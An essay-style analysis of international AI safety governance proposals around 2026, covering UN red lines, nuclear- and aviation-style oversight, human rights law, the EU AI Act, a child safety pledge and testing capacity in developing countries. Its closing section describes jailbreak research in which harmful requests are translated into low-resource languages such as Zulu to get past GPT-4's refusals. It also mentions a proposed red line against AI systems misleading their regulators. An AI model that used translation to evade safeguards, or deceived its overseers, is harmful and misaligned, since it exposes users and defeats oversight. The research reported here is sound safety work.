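| Development of superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Pro-Human declaration | Which training projects could produce it |

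Both lists are called red lines, but they would prohibit different things. Guterres's red line concerns how people use a system, so an inspector could check compliance by visiting a court and watching. Most of the Beijing red lines concern what a system is able to do, wherever it is and whether or not anyone has asked it to. Governments could therefore act before a cyberattack happened, but evaluators would have to show that a system lacks an ability, which they cannot yet do reliably. The scientists in Beijing seem to have foreseen part of this problem, because they added a red line against systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the others.

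### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Mottley held the Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Political interest was high by then. Global Issues reports that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017, though raising a concern in a speech commits a government to little.

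Guterres described his main request in two ways that day. He told the summit that member states should "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight, according to The Express Tribune. At the close, he told reporters he was calling on states to "begin discussions" on one, according to allAfrica. A government could satisfy the second request with a single meeting. Together, the two statements suggest talks that start soon and finish by November 2027, with the second Global Dialogue in May about halfway through. Even on that schedule, states would finish almost a year after the deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

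He said that the framework should include:

- shared safety measures, and clear safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

He also wanted countries to learn from one another's serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Including near misses is sensible because they are usually more common than disasters, and people can study them before anyone gets hurt.

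Guterres's envoy has described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation, which leaves it unclear how oversight would fit in. An overseer needs the right to enter a company's premises, see documents or test a model, and without a legal duty the company can refuse. The framework might rely on national laws for those rights, and the UN would then check whether governments use them. Or the overseer might only have the power to publish what it finds. Guterres has not said which he has in mind.

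The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Despite its title, it is mainly a request for money. Participants did discuss dangerous models, and Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

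Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call her country wrote with Norway. The summit gave that call's ideas a wider diplomatic audience, but the Bridgetown Call does not commit any government to tests or limits.

Some supporters had been impatient even before the summit. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. The most practical suggestions so far borrow from two existing institutions.

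### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the uranium and plutonium actually present. They also install cameras and seals and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar agency for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. Guterres said the next month that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create it.

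An AI agency would probably start by inspecting chips and data centres. Frontier developers train their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that may use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could keep a register of the chips, check that they are where their owners say, and examine records of the largest training runs. They could then test the resulting models, or check that someone qualified had.

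The analogy with nuclear safeguards works well for chips but poorly for models. Plutonium is scarce, radioactive and hard to make, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, and border detectors can't pick it up. There is also no agreed threshold for how much AI is enough to cause a catastrophe. Even for chips, inspections reveal only so much. The same chips can run a weather forecast or a cyberattack, so an inspector who finds them all in the right building still knows little about what they are doing.

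The two cases also differ politically. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers offer only some of their civilian facilities for inspection. An AI agency with the same arrangement would inspect Norway thoroughly but barely inspect the United States and China. In exchange for renouncing the bomb, countries also gained a right under the treaty to share in peaceful nuclear technology. The investment requested in Bridgetown could be part of a similar exchange for poorer countries, but the United States and China, which most need inspecting, would not need the help.

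People who cite the IAEA as a model for safety are often thinking of its compulsory inspections, which are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons rather than to make reactors safe. The agency's standards for operating reactors safely are mostly advisory, and its experts review a power station's safety when the government invites them.

### Certified regulators, as in civil aviation

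Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards for aviation, and national authorities license pilots, airlines and aircraft. The agency audits these authorities, checking for example whether a country has suitable laws, enough qualified inspectors and an independent way to investigate accidents. Countries can refuse entry to airlines from places whose oversight they do not trust.

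In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues adapted this arrangement, proposing an international body that would certify national regulators rather than companies. Member countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. The body would inspect a country's laws and its regulator's work, so it would need far fewer model testers than a nuclear-style agency. Governments might also find it easier to accept, because foreign inspectors would not enter their companies' data centres.

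This model needs competent national regulators. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found serious faults in how the US regulator had approved the aircraft. It had delegated much of the work to Boeing, and many other countries had relied on its approval. The dependence would be greater with AI, because few governments have staff who could test a frontier system, and most of the governments that do have them rely on the developer for access.

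The sanction would also be weaker. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and the authorities there can stop it. But a model can reach users over the internet, and if its developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. A small country that refuses a product may hurt its own businesses more than the seller. Mottley still wants buyers to have some power. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said it had to be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica. Such a switch could stop Barbadian offices from using a model, but it would not stop an agent abroad from attacking Barbadian banks.

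Aviation regulators also know what they are measuring, because engineers have decades of data on how wings and engines fail, and a second aircraft of the same type behaves much like the first. Investigators can usually establish why a crash happened. AI evaluators do not yet have comparable knowledge, though reports of incidents and near misses would help them acquire it. Aviation regulation seems the better model for commercial products, and the nuclear agency seems the better model for the largest training projects, which may become dangerous before there is any product.

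### Objections and replies

Critics say any threshold for "frontier" will go out of date. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by 80% each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today, one with the same abilities and presumably the same dangers would take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below the EU's threshold.

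One reply is to let officials revise the number, as the EU's law does. Another is to define the threshold by what a model can do. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues proposed that strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress slows. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but the rule would then depend entirely on the quality of the tests.

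The tests are the weak point, and a certificate based on poor tests may be worse than none if it leads a hospital or a bank to stop taking precautions. The scientists at the International Dialogues accept much of this. In Venice in September 2024, they called for research into how to verify the safety claims of developers and states, and for a requirement that developers make a convincing case for safety before deploying models above certain thresholds.

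Placing the burden of proof on the developer helps because a regulator can then refuse a model that nobody has shown to be safe, without having to prove it dangerous. Supporters can also point out that some baselines need no advanced science. A government can already check whether a company reports incidents, protects its weights from theft and gives evaluators access. The nuclear agency also began with weak methods. It failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and governments agreed on wider inspection powers only in 1997. This history offers some reassurance that institutions can improve, but less that they can keep up with AI, which will change a great deal over a similar period. On present evidence, the objection is a good argument against enforceable limits on what models can do, but a weak one against requirements for access, security and reporting.

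Another worry is that common rules would protect the companies and countries already in the lead. A ten-million-dollar test programme would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could end a university project. Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to frontier systems, and so would not cover university projects. This is a fair answer about small developers, but it does not help a Brazilian or Indian company that reaches the frontier in 2030 and has to pass tests the present leaders never faced. The nuclear treaty is again a discouraging precedent, since it recognises only countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers.

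The worry applies more to some measures than to others. Shared test methods could help newcomers, who would otherwise have to satisfy a different authority in every market. A halt to all frontier development is more likely to keep the current leaders ahead, at least if they may keep using the systems they have built. But the leaders are not the only supporters of a halt. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Guterres, who has not called for a moratorium, argued in Geneva that delay in making rules also favours the leaders, because the concentration of computing power, data and talent becomes harder to undo.

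Other critics object to the order of priorities. According to the AI Now Institute, civil society participants at the 2023 Bletchley summit urged governments to regulate well-established harms first, including those from software that manages workers or decides who gets social benefits. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, want AI safety broadened to cover social, political and economic effects.

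Guterres can reply that he has never asked governments to choose. In the same Geneva speech he proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can access, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and make it connect a child in distress to a person. But many of the systems that harm people now, such as a benefits office's fraud detector, are far from the frontier, so a baseline for frontier systems would not apply to them, however well governments enforced it.

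## The view that safety means protecting people's rights from harms already occurring

Even a simple program that a benefits office uses to detect fraud can wrongly flag a family and leave it without money for rent. People who approach AI safety through human rights think governments should address such harms at least as urgently as the risks from frontier systems. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, this was broadly the position of the European Union, Brazil, UNESCO, the UN human rights office and campaign groups such as WITNESS and the Algorithmic Justice League. Some of them also want rules for frontier systems, so they differ from Guterres and Bengio mostly on what to address first.

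### The argument from human rights law

Supporters of this view point to harms that AI is already causing. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the Scientific Panel, said in Geneva that in many homes, schools and workplaces the evidence that AI violates rights is "much more compelling" than the evidence that it benefits them, according to the United Nations' *GENEVA / AI SAFETY ACCOUNTABILITY* (2026). Sam Gregory runs WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video. He told the United Nations session on trustworthy AI that the word "safe" makes people think of catastrophes, but the most widespread harm is already occurring. People doubt what they see, and an official caught on camera can dismiss genuine footage as fake. Gregory called this a systemic safety risk because every other safeguard depends on people being able to tell what is real.

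Governments already have legal duties, as Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, pointed out in *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, the United Nations' Geneva session on the subject. More than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy and guarantees equal treatment and a remedy for violations. Those duties apply whether or not an official uses AI. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, said the problem was a lack of implementation and accountability rather than a lack of principles.

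Human rights treaties bind states, so a government has to pass laws to make companies comply. The UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to carry out *due diligence*, which means looking for ways their products could violate people's rights, preventing those violations, and putting right any harm. Nighat Dad, the founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, told the United Nations session that most AI companies' due diligence is really documentation. She said they do it after the main design decisions, chiefly where the law compels them, as in the EU, and then sell the same system in Pakistan or Kenya without an equivalent assessment.

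Supporters also argue that a system can work as its designers intended and still wrong someone. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. Police arrested him days later, apparently after face-recognition cameras had picked him out. The cameras had identified the right man, as they were designed to, but in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

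Technical tests can also hide failures. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but one was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.7% of the time. A single average would have hidden this gap. Buolamwini told the United Nations session that less than 5% of the data in a respected benchmark might represent most of the world's people. She also wants incident reports to record who suffered the harm as well as which model caused it, because otherwise nobody can arrange a remedy.

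### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's members adopted the oldest of the global instruments on 23 November 2021. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes safety and security as one of its ten principles. It defines safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack, while the General Assembly later left "safety" and "security" undefined.

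UNESCO's recommendation also contains a prohibition that campaigners still cite. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reports that governments agreed nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them accordingly. They also agreed that ultimate responsibility must always lie with a human being. Zachary Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law told the United Nations session that red lines were therefore "not a radical proposition". He noted that paragraph 5 of General Assembly resolution 78/265 also called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

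The Recommendation is soft law, however. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for surveillance. UNESCO cannot penalise these countries, but it offers two assessment tools, launched in December 2022.

In a *Readiness Assessment*, researchers and officials answer questions about a country's laws, institutions, education, economy and infrastructure, consult people outside government, and publish a report with recommendations. India's assessment, published in February 2026, drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). Officials use the *Ethical Impact Assessment* to examine a single AI system, ideally before signing a contract to buy it. They answer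 questions about its purpose, the people it could affect and the ways it could harm them.

UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, said in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* that UNESCO works with more than 80 countries and has trained more than 50,000 civil servants and people who work in the courts. This work helps governments that want to follow the Recommendation, but a government can publish a candid readiness report without then changing what it does.

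### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention would turn similar principles into legal duties. A government that joins must give people affected by an AI system enough information to challenge its decisions, and an effective way to complain. It must assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law repeatedly during a system's life, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention has no court of its own, but each government must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the other parties.

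These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that serve its purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the choices so far. Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The second option makes it easier for governments that dislike regulating companies to join, but it also lets two parties treat the same chatbot quite differently.

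The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research and development on systems not yet available for use.

The convention is not in force. In October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The Council of Europe requires five ratifications, at least three of them by its own member states, and three months must then pass. The EU is not a member state, so four more governments have to ratify, including at least three members. Even if they all ratified on 10 December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

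### The EU's AI Act

The EU already has binding rules for companies. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do:

| Tier | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; software that reads employees' emotions, with narrow exceptions | Prohibition |
| High risk | Ranking job applicants; assessing credit, benefits or asylum claims | Risk management, checks on data, records, human oversight, and proof of compliance before sale |
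| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, or labelling the content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Nothing specific to the tier |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It has to check the training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the software so that a person can understand and overrule it. It then declares that the product complies, usually after doing its own assessment. The employer has to put a competent person in charge of the software and tell applicants that it is being used. An employer that is a public authority also has to assess how the software will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. A company that breaks a prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

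The EU's duties for high-risk AI in uses like recruitment were due to start in August 2026. That year, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and postponed the duties for AI in already regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, to August 2028. One reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. If recruitment software unfairly rejects an applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still rely on data protection and equality law, but not on the new duties.

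In its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union recommended its risk-based rules to the world without mentioning the delay. However, legislators also made the Act stricter by adding a ban on sexual deepfakes, the Dutch minister for the digital economy told the United Nations session.

Campaigners also criticise the Act for excluding systems used only for national security or defence, and for sometimes letting a developer decide that its product is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow task. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Geneva the day after the Dialogue called for closing the Act's loopholes.

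### The AI Child Safety Pledge

The pledge Guterres proposed in Geneva has three rules for any AI system a child can reach: "prove it is safe", "zero tolerance for sexual abuse" and "never leave a child in crisis alone".

It is unclear who is supposed to sign the pledge. Its rules are for companies, but *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, from the UN information office UNRIC, describes a pledge for nations to adopt. There seems to be no public list of governments or companies that have signed it. The ideas behind it have wider support. Thirteen UN agencies signed a joint statement on AI and children's rights, and 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* traces the first rule to that statement. In 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to principles against AI-generated images of child abuse, according to The Star's *Tech giants agree to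 child safety principles around generative AI* (2024).

Under the first rule, a company needs child-specific safety testing and independent oversight before it deploys a system. Children can use almost every free chatbot, so the rule would cover most of the industry. Testers would have to write as an eight-year-old and as a fifteen-year-old for weeks, because children may become attached to a chatbot slowly. Alvitta Ottley of the Scientific Panel told the United Nations session that there is so little evidence about how AI affects children partly because of the ethical safeguards for research on them, which she does not want to weaken.

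The second rule requires companies to stop their AI from generating sexual images of children, and to detect, report and remove any that appear. Companies can compare uploads with databases of known images, but a newly generated image won't be in them. Testing models is also difficult because in many countries it is a crime to produce such an image, even to find out whether a model can. Livingstone added that offenders can retrain open models on abuse material. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot remove copies from other people's computers.

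The third rule, which is the hardest to follow, is that the system must stop and connect a child to a person when the child shows signs of distress. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the opening session about a 14-year-old boy who died in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that never suggested he call for help.

Suppose children have a million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 1,000 of these show real distress. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 950 conversations showing distress and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Helplines would need staff in every language the chatbot supports, and a company might be tempted to make the detector less sensitive to save money. The pledge sets no threshold for how many children in distress can be missed before it is broken.

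Brazilian law now imposes some comparable duties. João Brant, a Brazilian official, told the United Nations session on human rights that platforms must now build in protection for children from the design stage, verify ages, and limit features that encourage excessive use, such as endless scrolling. They may not use children's personal data to target advertisements at them. A decree of June 2026 also prohibits creating synthetic intimate images of real people. A Brazilian regulator can punish companies that ignore these rules, whereas ignoring the pledge risks only bad publicity.

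### Whether an inspector could check these duties

Some rights are fairly easy to turn into checkable requirements. Türk said that human oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time, independence and power to alter or stop a system. An inspector at the benefits office could ask for that person's name and count the decisions they make. If one official approves 240 of the detector's recommendations in an eight-hour day, each gets two minutes, which is probably too little time to read a file. The inspector could also ask how often the official overrules the detector and how long a family waits for an appeal.

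AI agents make people's rights harder to protect, since several agents may contribute to one decision. Moroccan minister Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni proposed that public services keep a record of what each agent does, name a person responsible for people's rights, and offer redress as quickly as the system acts. The Dutch government publishes a register of algorithms it uses, so people can at least find out which ones to ask about.

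Equal treatment is harder to check because there are several ways to measure it. Suppose the detector examines two groups in which the true rate of fraud differs:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People committing fraud | 200 | 100 |
| People flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged people who are committing fraud | 160 | 80 |
| Innocent people flagged | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |

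The detector catches 80% of the fraud in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are guilty. Yet it is more than twice as likely to accuse an innocent person in group A as in group B. Better programming could remove this conflict only by eliminating the detector's mistakes. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that an imperfect system cannot equalise all these measures at once when the true rates differ between groups. Human rights law prohibits discrimination but does not specify which measure to use, so a legislator or a court has to choose.

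In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to look for likely welfare fraud. The judges found that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because the system was too secret for anyone to check. They could reach this finding without knowing how often the system made mistakes. The ruling is good evidence that existing law can protect people from AI, but campaigners had to bring the case, and the government had already been using the system for years.

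Individuals would find it hard to prove that an AI system had harmed them. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs a research centre at the National Law University in Delhi, asked in Geneva how people can do so when they have no access to the model. She suggested that companies might have to show that their systems had not caused the harm.

### Governments that read rights differently

The ruling in Glukhin's case also shows how little a court can do about a government that rejects its authority. Russia had left the Council of Europe by the time the judges ruled. China, which has signed but never ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, accepts fewer international duties on privacy and speech than Brazil does. The Freedom Online Coalition, which wants AI governance based on human rights law, has 41 member countries, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global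 Dialogue on AI* (2026). UN members outside the coalition have not all rejected this approach, but they may understand it differently.

Even speakers sympathetic to this view used the language of rights for very different purposes. At the United Nations session, Universal Music Group cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in support of artists' control over their recordings. South Korea's ambassador called access to AI a basic right, and Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, said the same of information about AI's energy use. Each claim has some merit, but a regulator with a small budget would still not know which to act on first.

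Countries may find it easiest to agree on protecting children. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and few governments would defend a chatbot that produces sexual images of children. The American exception matters because many of the largest AI companies are American, though American law also prohibits such images. Shumaila Hussaini Shahani of the Tech Global Institute proposed a minimum of disclosure, a way to contest decisions, and a remedy for everyone affected, which might also attract wide support. Countries could differ on anything beyond that minimum. But a government that uses AI to watch its critics would probably still refuse to let them contest the surveillance.

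### Risks with no present victim

Human rights courts usually hear from people who have already suffered harm. To bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights, an applicant must claim to be the victim of a violation. That is difficult when the claim rests on the possibility that a laboratory will lose control of an AI model.

Human rights law includes some duties to prevent harm. The right to life can require a government to take reasonable steps against a danger it knows about. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. It rejected complaints from four elderly women because they did not qualify as victims, but accepted one from an association they belonged to. A campaign group could try a similar argument about AI, though it would have less scientific agreement to rely on.

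Türk's argument also covers future harms. In September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that weak regulation and slow global governance could expose humanity to unprecedented risks (Farzan, 2026, *Handful of Men Have Almost Unlimited Power Over AI*). Participants at the Global Network Initiative's meeting wanted policymakers to act on harms that human rights groups have documented, without waiting for scientific consensus. Supporters of frontier rules also argue for acting before the science is settled, but they have fewer victims' accounts to draw on for many of the dangers that concern them.

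Human rights law provides most of what a government needs to oversee a fraud detector, because a person can complain, an official must answer, and a court can order a change. The law can also give a government a reason to protect an unreleased model that thieves might copy, but it can't provide the security standard or the test. The EU seems to accept this, because the AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including evaluations and protection against theft, whether or not anyone can show that a model has violated their rights.

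## The view that no country is safe without the capacity to check AI for itself

The EU can require developers to evaluate their most capable models, and it employs specialists who can interpret the results. Most governments have neither a market of that size nor the specialists. Many developing countries consider this a safety problem in itself and argue that making AI safe includes *capacity-building*, which means helping countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use, test and govern AI.

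Pakistan made the fullest case for this view in July 2026, in the Geneva session recorded as the United Nations' *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI*. Its delegate said that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess" and asked who defines safety, and in whose interest. According to the delegate, a few states and companies set the benchmarks, often through national institutes in which most of the world has no voice, and everyone else has to accept assurances they cannot verify.

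This can be a problem even when the developer is honest and careful. Suppose a company in California tests whether its chatbot will help with fraud by asking it to write emails that pretend to come from a bank. The chatbot refuses nearly every time. But in Tanzania many people keep money on their phones, and a swindler might send a text in Swahili about a transfer that went to the wrong number. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses mobile-money scams in East African languages as an example of misuse that today's safeguards may not fit. A tester in California probably would not think to try this scam, but someone who knows how people in Tanzania get cheated would.

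The Costa Rican co-chair told the United Nations session that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". The countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks get measured, which languages the tests cover and whose certificates count. Some rich countries share this worry. In September, President Macron told the General Assembly that states should be able to audit AI models themselves rather than depend on a handful of private actors, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

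### Access, testing and a say in the rules

Speakers who call for capacity often ask for several things, including access to AI, the ability to test it and a say in the rules. For example, a hospital in Addis Ababa that wants software to read chest X-rays has access if it can get the software, pay for it and keep it running. It has the ability to test if someone can first try the software on a few hundred Ethiopian X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed. Ethiopia has a say in the rules if its experts take part when a standards body decides what the makers of such software must prove.

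A country can have any one of these without the others. Millions of people use free chatbots in countries where no official could test one. A government can sign every declaration without employing any testers. A tester in a small country can find and report a fault, but the company may decide the market is too small to justify fixing it.

South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits the New Delhi summit with promoting the call to democratise AI resources. That call is mainly about access. Brazil told the United Nations session that developing countries should help to shape the rules and not merely take them. Five of the UN's resident coordinators, who lead its work in individual countries, asked for help to govern AI, "not simply to use it", through better-equipped regulators, judges and civil servants.

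Governments that agree on the need for capacity can still disagree about how independent to be. Pakistan's delegate called AI sovereignty, especially over infrastructure, integral to trust. South Africa's delegate accepted digital sovereignty as a legitimate goal but warned that pursuing it could create regulatory silos and uneven standards. Ethiopia, which has an AI institute and plans an AI university, said that countries working alone could not make their rules compatible.

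Testing is the most directly connected to safety. Access can make people safer, for instance where a clinic has no radiologist, but it can also expose them to a bad product. Having a say in the rules is mostly about fairness, though it also makes it more likely that someone will ask about Swahili text messages.

### Who has the computers and who has the staff

Countries other than the United States and China had 10% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, according to the Scientific Panel, and produced 13 of that year's 107 notable AI models. These figures are rough, because researchers know about only some of the world's clusters and deciding which models are notable takes judgement, but the gap is too large for better counting to remove. Jason Slater, speaking for the UN's industrial development agency in IGF's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), said roughly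 30 countries have AI computing power. Africa attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024, the Costa Rican co-chair said, and 5G networks reached 12% of its population in 2025, compared with 70% in Asia and the Pacific.

If safety required a country to make its own AI from start to finish, no country would be safe, because even the leaders are not self-sufficient. According to the Scientific Panel, one European company, ASML, has at least 80% of the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia makes a similar share of those chips. Companies, rather than governments, produced 91% of the notable models.

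Checking AI takes much less computing power than building it. A server that takes five seconds per answer can finish 10,000 test questions in about 14 hours, while training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Tests of AI agents take longer, and expert testers are expensive, but a country with 1% of the world's chips could still do a lot of testing. A country's share of computing power is therefore better evidence of whether it can build AI than of whether it can check it.

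The shortage of people and institutions is more relevant. Only 26.8% of the African states for which Segun and colleagues had data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and no African country had an AI safety institute when they wrote in August 2025. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research studio, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides in AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. The Scientific Panel reports that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules.

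### The 118 countries

When speakers discuss exclusion, the figure they quote most often is the 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The Panel took it from a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, but the count goes back to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that Guterres appointed. The experts chose seven non-UN initiatives, including the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

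The figure was a fair measure of membership in those seven initiatives in 2024, but it is a poor measure of participation in late 2026. It left out UNESCO's Recommendation, and it predates both the New Delhi declaration and the Global Dialogue, to which 163 countries sent delegations. Guterres's remark in Bridgetown that 111 countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI is also hard to take literally, since the General Assembly had already adopted several resolutions on the subject.

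Formal membership is also not enough for a country to take part, because its experts have to be able to attend. Geetha Raju of the Centre for Responsible AI, at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, was due to speak at the United Nations session on how to report AI incidents. A colleague read her statement and explained that she could not get a visa at such short notice. ITU reports that Linda Bonyo, who heads the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi, complained that even well-meaning discussions of AI governance cluster in Geneva. A researcher from Nairobi who wants to attend has to pay for flights and a hotel in one of the world's most expensive cities.

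Visa statistics suggest that these cases are not unusual. In 2024 the countries of Europe's Schengen area, which includes Switzerland, refused nearly half of the short-stay visa applications made in Pakistan, compared with about 15% worldwide, according to European Commission figures. Diplomats can generally get in, but academics and campaigners, who may know most about how AI fails in their country, more often have trouble. Holding the next Dialogue in New York may not help them, because the United States has also tightened its visa rules since 2025.

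### Safeguards in languages with little training data

The best evidence for local testing comes from studies that test models in different languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into other languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and translated its answers back into English. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79% of the requests, while one who tried Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi would have succeeded with 11%.

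The likely explanation is that GPT-4 had picked up some Zulu from its general training but learned to refuse harmful requests mostly from examples in English and other major languages. It sometimes misunderstood a request in a language like Zulu or gave a garbled answer, so fewer attacks succeeded. A model that learned better Zulu without better safeguards could therefore become more dangerous.

Users can also get harmful answers without trying to defeat the safeguards. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Yue Deng, Wenxuan Zhang and colleagues had people translate 315 unsafe English prompts into nine languages. Harmful answers were about three times as likely in languages with little training data, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, as in languages with a lot.

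The remedy can be simple once someone has found the problem. For *All Languages Matter* (2024), Wenxuan Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT in ten widely spoken languages. They cut the share of unsafe answers in languages other than English from 19.1% to 9.7% by changing only the instructions that accompanied each question.

All three teams tested models from 2023, so their percentages do not describe products on sale in December 2026. The Scientific Panel reported in July that models still produce unsafe answers more readily in such languages, but it relied partly on Wang's study. The lack of up-to-date figures is a reason to pay for more testing. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have enough speakers, digital use and data for AI developers to include them properly. Latvia's delegate, whose language has two million speakers, noted that AI costs several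 times as much to use in small languages because models break their words into more pieces and companies charge by the piece. Testing in those languages costs more for the same reason.

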